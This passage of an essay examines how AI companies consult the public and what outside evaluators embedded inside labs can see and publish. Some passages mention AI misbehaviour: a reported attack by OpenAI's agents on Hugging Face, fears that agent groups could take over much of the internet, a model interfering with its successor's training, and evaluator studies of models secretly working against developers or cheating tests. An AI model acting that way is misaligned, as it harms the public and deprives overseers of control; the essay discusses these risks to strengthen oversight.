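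OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views correctly. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the most influence over the lowest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that staff from across the company approve the final updates and that public feedback is one of several inputs.

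### How much an average hides

In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the data. Besides ranking the responses, participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version has up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither request. That makes it easier to use, but a developer who read only that version wouldn't know that participants had disagreed.

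Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. Individuals preferred the response that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. So a developer can learn much more about what a crowd prefers than about what any one person in it wants.

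### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's experiments gave people more time to think. In October 2023, a few weeks after the company announced its AI assistant, it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum was a Deliberative Poll, with balanced briefings, small-group discussions by video and a chance to question experts.

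Meta and its partners asked participants how chatbots should treat people and where chatbots should get their information. Most participants in each country thought a chatbot could behave like a human, or use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, as long as the user knew. Meta held a second forum in 2024, asking people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

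These forums are better evidence of considered opinion than a Polis vote, because the participants heard arguments they hadn't thought of. But Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the answers. It said the results would inform its work on generative AI, a promise too vague for outsiders to check.

### Interviewing 80,508 people

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude. The 80,508 people who took part lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages. The interviewer asked each person a fixed set of questions and followed up on the answers. Other versions of Claude then sorted the interviews by subject.

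Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the largest group, 19%, mainly wanted AI to help them do better work. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). About 7% raised the possibility that AI could become uncontrollable or cause human extinction. Many people mentioned a hope and a closely related fear. For example, those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it.

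An interview can reveal things a vote can't. Someone may ask for faster emails, then explain that they want more time with their children. Human interviewers would have taken years to question thousands of people this way, at great expense.

But the interviewer first asked what people would want if they could "wave a magic wand", and only later what might go wrong, and everyone interviewed already used Claude. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but making an unrepresentative sample larger doesn't make it representative. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, collected more than two million postal replies and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states.

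At about the same time, Anthropic ran its first survey of the general public, which included the people who had been missing, those who didn't use AI. Among the 51,993 people surveyed, weighted to match the US population, 70% of those who didn't use AI at all were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day (Anthropic, 2026). People who used AI daily both at work and at home were also much less likely to want development slowed or stopped.

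One survey question covered the pace of development. It asked people to choose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, and 27% included slowing development for safety. Far more chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but the only specific results it describes are work with scientists and charities and further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing.

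### What the companies did not ask

The exercises took place at different stages, but none of them asked whether a particular model should exist.

| Exercise | Stage | Who set the question | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | Post-training | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's risk ranking (2023) | Testing and release | OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project | Meant to inform tests and release criteria |
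| OpenAI's grants (2023) | Research into methods | Ten teams, on a theme OpenAI chose | OpenAI set up a team |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study (2025) | Post-training | OpenAI | Some rules reworded, two popular requests not adopted |
| Meta's forums (2023 and 2024) | After the launch of a chatbot | Meta and its partners | A general promise to use the results |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | After release | Anthropic | More research |
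| Anthropic's public survey (2025) | No particular model | Anthropic | A baseline for later surveys |

Each company chose questions that it could answer without giving up anything it badly wanted, though there are also innocent reasons for the choice. Researchers who work on post-training can change a constitution, but they can't cancel a training run. People can also judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, whereas a question about a training run needs a long explanation.

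A developer could use the same software to ask about a training run, but the Polis rule wouldn't settle a yes-or-no question. Suppose 90% of one group want the run to go ahead and 90% of the other want it stopped. "Go ahead" scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and "stop" scores the same, even if one group is ten times the size of the other. Given a tie, the company would probably do what it had already planned.

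The rule would be more useful for finding conditions that both groups support. If 85% of each group agreed that outside testers must be able to halt the run, that statement would score about 0.72 and could top the list. The company would then have a specific demand to accept or refuse in public, and would know that the demand didn't come only from people who oppose AI.

### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

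The newest proposal would have people take part through AI agents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an agent interviews someone and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, hope that agents could represent people in many more discussions than anyone has time to attend, including technical ones.

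The researchers first tried the system with agents representing invented people. In 1,000 discussions, these agents drafted rules for "swarms" of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Real people don't agree that easily about AI, so the researchers forced the agents to choose by having them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

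In almost 6,000 of these discussions, the researchers varied how the agents behaved and measured how close the final budget came to what each invented person wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence and those based on Mistral's model had the least. These factors are unrelated to whose argument is better, and a person who knew about them could use them to get more than a fair share of influence.

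The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of taking part:

- In direct discussion, the person joined a text conversation with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With a representative, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four invented interviews and wrote the policy alone.

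People preferred to speak for themselves, rating direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues say the representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

The 68% comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The effect sizes for the other two imply about 58% when people compared the three methods at the end, and 40% for the ratings they gave along the way. The result for fairness is stronger, because the difference between the representative and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

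Even the "direct" discussion contained only one human, so the study can't show how an agent compares with a citizens' assembly, where people argue with their neighbours. Participants split evenly on whether they would rather have an agent or talk to other humans. Most said their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

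People also changed their own views slightly more when they spoke for themselves. This matters because one purpose of deliberation is to let people reconsider. An agent working from someone's earlier views can't determine how a good argument would have changed those views.

Simulated people can't authorise anything, because they have no interests at stake in the decision. If a million of them agreed to a training run, that would at best predict whether the public would agree. Even an accurate prediction wouldn't be the public's consent, just as an accurate poll doesn't replace an election.

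An agent that speaks for a real person has a better claim, because people can choose to act through someone else, as when a client authorises a lawyer to settle a case. But the client chooses the lawyer, sets limits, hears what happened and can dismiss the lawyer. In the study, the researchers chose the model and wrote its instructions. If a developer did the same before a training run, it would be asking the public for permission while also supplying the public's representatives.

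Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss private information that companies can't share with the public. That would make it even harder to treat an agent's agreement as consent, because the person it represents couldn't find out what the agent had agreed to or why.

The researchers recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. Someone who can't spare six weekends for an assembly could use an agent to follow it and send in questions, as long as they approve anything the agent says in their name. A developer could also test a draft briefing on invented people to find the confusing parts before real people read it.

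## Deciding what participants are told and what stays secret

People consulted about a planned training run know only what the developer tells them. If the developer tells them too little, they can't give informed consent or even useful advice. But telling them everything could help rivals build the same model sooner, thieves locate it, and criminals misuse it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is stronger, because withholding instructions for a weapon protects everyone, including the people on the panel. Keeping a training method secret mainly protects the company's profits, unless helping its rivals would also make AI more dangerous.

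### What a lay panel needs

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses eight kinds of information that a company could share before a training run, and the harm that sharing each might do. He thinks the paperwork would be a small burden because companies already have all of this information. The table below draws on his account and adds two things he leaves out, the model's purpose and the training methods.

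| What the developer knows | What a lay panel needs | Harm from publishing the details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the model is for, who wants it and who would profit | Small, apart from product plans that a rival could copy |
| Scale and dates | Rough size compared with earlier models, and when the decision closes | Rivals could estimate costs and release dates and change their own plans |
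| Expected abilities | What the model will probably be able to do, and how sure the developer is | Rivals would learn how far ahead the company is |
| Data | The kinds of source, who gave permission, and whether it includes dangerous biology | Rivals could copy a valuable collection, and copyright owners could sue |
| Training methods | Almost nothing | Rivals could make faster progress |
| Security | Whether an independent expert thinks it is good enough | Attackers could find weaknesses |
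| Risk estimates | The estimates, the reasons for them and who disagrees | Small for the numbers, but large for details of how to misuse the model |
| Tests | Who will test the model, how long they will have and what would stop the run | Small, since companies usually publish much of this afterwards |

Belfield is mostly interested in helping governments and testers prepare for a new model, which may explain why a model's purpose isn't on his list. Lay people tend to ask about purpose early, as participants in the SPICE workshops did, and it is one of the easiest things to disclose. A panel can mostly do without details of methods and security, the two most dangerous things to publish.

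Deciding what to tell participants about the model's expected abilities and risks is particularly hard. A panel can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing roughly how capable the model will be, but the evidence for that often includes measurements of the company's progress that competitors would want.

Facts that seem harmless on their own can also reveal something when combined. Suppose a company says it will use 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, anyone, including a competitor, can work out that the run will take about 3 × 10^26 operations (100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds). Belfield sees this as an advantage, because outsiders can check whether the dates, computing power, data and expected abilities fit together, and can ask questions if they don't.

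Some of these secrets will come out anyway. Belfield points out that satellites can see large data centres and their power supplies, and that a one-gigawatt cluster of chips makes economic sense only for training a frontier model.

### Secrets that people know about

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson discussed the same conflict in government. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies work only if they are secret. For example, unmarked police cars would be useless if the police published the cars' number plates.

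One solution is to debate the general policy in public and keep the particulars secret. The public could decide, for example, whether the police may use unmarked cars at all. Another is to keep the policy secret and publish it later. Thompson thought neither was enough by itself, because officials could still abuse them. He argued that secrecy is legitimate only if the decision to keep something secret is itself public. Citizens then know what kind of thing officials are hiding and why, and can object.

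A company that wants the public to accept a risk needs a better reason for withholding information than owning it. Thompson was writing about governments, and the law normally lets a company keep its trade secrets, but a secret such as a soft drink recipe doesn't put people who never buy the drink at risk.

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished secrets by whether outsiders know they exist. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is keeping something from them and can roughly guess what it is about, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. Most secrets fall in between, so Pozen asked how many people know of a secret, what kinds of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

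Models that companies use internally without announcing are fairly deep secrets by these standards. Thousands of people may know about such a model, but nearly all of them work for the same company and have similar reasons to want it to succeed. Outsiders may hear nothing for months. People generally assume that AI companies have unreleased models, which makes the secret a little shallower, but this doesn't help outsiders notice that one of them is unusually dangerous.

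A company can make a deep secret shallow by disclosing very little. For example, Anthropic's chart of its training progress revealed three unreleased models without explaining how the company had made them. Before training, a company could similarly announce a planned run, say what the model is for, and list the subjects it is withholding information about, with a reason for each. This would meet Thompson's condition, and a panel could at least debate whether the reasons were good enough.

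### Who has to be told before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training", and to be open about how they did it, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

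Belfield's list is his reading of what these promises could mean in practice. On security, for instance, a company could tell the public that its defences meet its own commitments and tell the government exactly what those defences are. For most of the other items, he says only that someone must weigh the costs against the benefits, and under the commitments the company does this.

Belfield wrote in January 2025, when an American executive order still required companies to report their plans for very large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

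Since August 2025, EU law has required companies to notify the European Commission of models that pose a systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it should cover some models that California's law misses. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers are also expected to estimate the computing power before the main training run starts, so the Commission should often receive notice before then. However, the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how it applies to models that a company keeps for its own staff.

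The notice goes only to officials, as do California's reports on internal use. Those officials could use the information to judge whether a panel's briefing is honest, but nobody has assigned them to do so.

### Consulting people without publishing everything

A company could avoid the problem by asking participants about a class of systems instead of its own project. A panel might discuss whether anyone should train a model they expect could carry out a large cyberattack on its own, and under what conditions. This is Thompson's first solution, and it requires no secrecy. But someone then has to decide whether a particular model belongs to the class. If the developer decides, it can predict that its next model will fall just short of the limit, and nobody outside the company will be able to dispute the prediction.

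A developer could show a panel the real plan and bind its members to confidentiality. Ordinary people have kept more sensitive secrets. When a London court tried Erol Incedal on a terrorism charge in 2014 and 2015, it held most of the trial in private, and two juries heard the secret evidence. The first couldn't agree and the second acquitted him. Judges have since refused to let the few journalists who were present report what they heard, so the public still doesn't know why he was acquitted.

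A confidential AI panel would have the same weakness. Its members could reach a well-informed decision, but everyone else would have to take it on trust. Members might also leak information. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 13% for a panel of 14 and 63% for an assembly of 100. A small panel would add little to this risk when most of the company's staff already know about a model, but staff could lose their jobs for leaking, a deterrent panel members wouldn't face. Members would also need to avoid trading on what they learned, since news of a powerful unreleased model could move share prices.

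A third possibility is for a trusted expert to see everything and answer the panel's questions. British courts do something like this in national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't. Once the advocates have seen it, they usually can't discuss the case with that person without permission, which makes it hard to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that, in cases about control orders, the government must disclose enough of the allegations for the person to give the advocate effective instructions. A lay panel similarly needs to know enough about the plan to ask good questions, or the expert will choose the questions as well as answer them.

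Publishing the secret material later at least gives the company a reason to be honest, because people will eventually compare the briefing with the facts. The delay could be short. At the rate METR has measured, AI models' time horizons roughly triple in six months, so a six-month-old training method would be worth much less to a rival. But the material would still be published only after the training run. People may also speak less freely if they expect publication. The US Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, and Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that its officials voiced less disagreement once they knew the transcripts would be published.

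### What redacted reports leave out

Companies already publish reports on the risks of their models with some passages removed. Anthropic has also let outsiders read the full versions. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions an earlier report in which METR had read five passages withheld from the public.

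These reviews have caught real problems. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers without the survey details would have had trouble spotting that error. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

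Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a public version can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public one, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A panel deciding whether development is going too fast would have got a different impression from each version.

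### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious attempt to solve this problem is to put outside experts inside the companies. These embedded evaluators have lasting access to a company's systems, similar to an employee's, and report their findings to everyone else.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made this the first part of a plan for slowing AI down. He wanted to slow down partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

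He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't propose to stop training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He added that more time for public deliberation was "surely a good thing". He committed Anthropic to using outside evaluators immediately and asked governments to make other companies do the same. On 12 September Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI.

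Access inside the company matters because most outside testing used to happen just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model used internally could also interfere with its successor's training before anyone outside had tested it.

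Evaluators had seen unreleased models before the pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

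The first big test of the arrangement came in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal measurements and the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to specify, though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

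But readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe roughly what was missing, which made the secrets shallow in Pozen's terms. The public still had to rely on METR's judgment, as METR said, "much more than would be ideal".

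This was also the kind of evidence a panel would most need. If people wanted a speed limit on AI development, someone would have to measure its speed, and these measurements were too sensitive to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research and Transluce have published more of their terms than the other two.

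| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
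| Limits on publication | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Both organisations can tell readers how these limits affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. But some of the limits are severe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. The full report on internal models, the ones the public knows least about, will go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

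In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the evaluators are credible and their work is valuable, but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's rule that it can report what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may make it hard to quote an employee who contradicts the official account, although Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

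In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluator organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

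### Can guests be a check on their host?

Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the law requires bank supervisors to be there, and that banks face heavy fines if they don't cooperate. An AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

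Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that they aren't independent if the company or its investors pay them well, but that if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the most likely outcome is something like Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

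The comparison with Enron is too harsh in one respect. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting money from OpenAI either. METR also published a conclusion about acceleration that was awkward for Anthropic, which was asking people to trust it.

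The worry about jobs is stronger. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods, but a few months' wait is unlikely to deter someone who could earn several times as much.

Karpf is right that evaluators need legal backing, but a law wouldn't be enough by itself. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, even though they had legal authority over them. American nuclear regulators, who station inspectors inside plants, limit each inspector to seven years at a site to prevent them from getting too close to the people they inspect.

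Amodei wants a law too, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for it: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Karpf's deeper complaint is that a company shouldn't design its own regulation, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Congress could meet this objection by choosing the evaluators and writing the redaction rules itself. But Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

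The evaluators study how companies train, test and use models, but their published terms don't mention advising the public on whether a training run should start. They could do this in a consultation held before training. A panel could send its questions to a METR team inside the company, which would read the plans, answer what it could and say where the company had stopped it. The panel could then refuse to approve the run if the missing evidence was too important.

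### Does openness make the race worse?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that sharing too much could make advanced AI more dangerous. If companies publish their methods, their rivals catch up, and the leader has less time for safety. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and wants to spend four months making its model safe. If openness cuts that lead to two months, the company has to choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead.

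Bostrom was more favourable to sharing safety techniques and being open about goals than to some other kinds of openness. But *Racing to the Precipice*, which he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016, suggests that even knowing how capable the other teams are can be dangerous. In its mathematical model, each team can give up some safety to go faster. Teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a good reason to trade safety for speed.

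Rivals can also race because they don't know how far along the others are. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this fear helped justify a large American build-up. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. AI companies that can't see one another's progress may also assume the worst, and Amodei's plan depends on rivals being able to check that everyone has slowed down.

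Regulators learn some things in confidence and employees can speak out, so it is a little too strong to claim, as critics of secrecy do, that secrecy removes the only outside check on these companies. But a regulator who knows about a model may have no power to stop it, and the public can't press anyone to act on something it hasn't heard of. Without METR's review, people outside Anthropic would have known only that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two.

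Bostrom's argument is a good reason to keep training methods secret, and perhaps detailed measurements of progress, but a poor one for hiding that a run is planned, what the model is for, who will test it or what would make the company stop. Anthropic and OpenAI each already assume the other is training its next model, so each would learn very little from an announcement confirming it.

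## Binding the developer and judging the result

A panel can study a company's plan and reach a careful decision, but the company is free to ignore it. The company therefore has to say before the first meeting how it will use the decision, and someone else has to be able to hold it to that commitment.

### Four promises, from weakest to strongest

The weakest useful promise is to publish a reply to each recommendation. The company keeps all of its power to decide, but outsiders can see which recommendations it rejected and judge its reasons. A general statement that the results will inform the company's work, like the one Meta made after its forums, isn't enough.

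A company can go further and promise to adopt each recommendation unless it explains why not. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had a similar duty to follow a code on how to run their boards or tell shareholders why they didn't. Shareholders who dislike the explanation can vote against the directors, but panel members have no such vote, and an AI company could reject a recommendation just by saying it disagrees. It should therefore say beforehand which reasons will count, such as illegality or a danger the panel didn't know about.

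A stage gate with stated conditions, like the one for the SPICE balloon, binds the company more tightly. For a training run, the gate is best placed just before the company commits the computing power. If the company both writes the conditions and judges whether it has met them, the gate is only an internal checklist.

The strongest promise is to give an outside body a veto over the training run, even if the company has met every condition. Nantucket's residents can similarly refuse engineered mice that they helped to design. But a company can usually take back a veto it grants voluntarily, so a veto is most secure when a law creates it.

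The public may not want a citizens' panel to hold a veto. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People in all three countries were very reluctant to give such panels binding power, and they also wanted safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority for its recommendations.

### How much power each promise transfers

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" for describing how much power an organisation has handed over, based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The paper's main example is a company writing rules on how its AI models may try to persuade people. The last column of the table roughly matches the four promises.

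| Level | What the public process does | Closest promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing, because the company writes the rules alone | None |
| L1 | Makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes | A published reply |
| L2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company changes or rejects them by a procedure fixed beforehand | Adopt or explain |
| L3 | Writes rules that the company can't reject, unless they prove infeasible | A stage gate with conditions set by a panel |
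| L4 | Starts automatically whenever a stated condition is met, and is binding | A gate or a panel's veto before every large training run |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None |

The match is only rough because the levels describe power given to a democratic process. A veto held by a committee of scientists who consulted no one would not count.

Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's public constitution as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had said beforehand how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it would reject them. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews what Meta removes from its platforms, at L4 for individual posts but only L1 for its advice on policy. They note that Meta didn't design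 the board to represent the public.

A higher level isn't always better, since a company that binds itself to a badly informed panel is stuck with a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore list 13 qualities to check first, including whether the members represent the population, whether anyone could manipulate the process, and whether the company has the legal means to bind itself.

They think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. A frontier training run that carries a risk of catastrophe meets all three conditions. Yet the AI companies' public exercises on how their models should behave have all stayed at about L1.

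### Setting the conditions beforehand

In May 2026, Bachmann and colleagues used social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, to identify which decisions in development the public could make. They start with whether to allow the system at all, then go through the data, its labels, the model's architecture, the training objectives, fine-tuning, release and behaviour in use. Few people have opinions about architecture, but many may care about what it affects, such as energy use and how easily anyone can explain the model's decisions.

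One useful idea for a stage gate is to replace a single yes-or-no vote with tests and pass marks that people agree on before development starts.

Choosing the tests means electing several winners at once. Suppose a panel of 100 must pick five tests. Sixty members vote for the same five tests of whether criminals could misuse the model, and the other 40 vote for five tests of whether it might escape human control. If the tests with the most votes win, all five will be about misuse. A proportional rule would choose three about misuse and two about control.

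Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting pass marks at the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Suppose five people name the highest chance of a serious accident they would accept: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The average is 4.6% and the median is 1%. If the last person exaggerates and says 100%, the average rises to 20.6%, but the median is still 1%. But nearly half of the group may want a stricter limit than the median. For a risk of catastrophe, it might be better to pick a limit that three-quarters of the group can accept.

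Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing the tests and the pass marks together, and they haven't tried their proposals with real participants. They propose requiring separate permission for each use of a system. That could work for software that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose model has too many uses, so a panel would have to set limits on its dangerous abilities instead.

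### Why companies rarely get this far

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) describes participation inside commercial AI labs before most of the companies' public experiments with it. Between spring 2022 and the following winter, the British research institute interviewed nine people who worked on participation in industry and three outside experts. The interviewees named 19 methods, from citizens' juries to user testing, but said labs used them only occasionally.

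Quick consultation late in development was the most common approach. Sometimes it involved only specialists in fields such as law or health, and no members of the public. One interviewee described specialists who signed confidentiality agreements and whose work became the company's property. Another said "the public doesn't meaningfully participate" at their company.

The interviewees blamed cost, managers with other priorities, their own isolation from product teams, and commercial secrecy. They also found participation harder to organise for general-purpose models. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems were, and several interviewees were reluctant to give details.

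Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share decision-making power more widely, but only 11% of the developers gave a similar reason. Most wanted to understand people's needs or make the product easier to use.

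In the survey, 28% of respondents (about 36 people) said their system affected the general public, but only 4% (about five) had involved the public. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Usually management set the purpose, and outsiders then tried out a prototype. Eight interviewees said that what outsiders told them could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and one worried about getting "answers we don't want".

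Most of the people surveyed came from a paid survey platform, and they worked on many kinds of AI, so the results may not hold for frontier developers. But the findings cast doubt on Ovadya and colleagues' argument that companies have good business reasons to share power because regulation or a loss of public trust would hurt them more. Even if those reasons exist, few managers seem to recognize them. A company is unlikely to accept a binding gate unless a government, a large customer or its own staff insist on one.

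### How to judge a consultation

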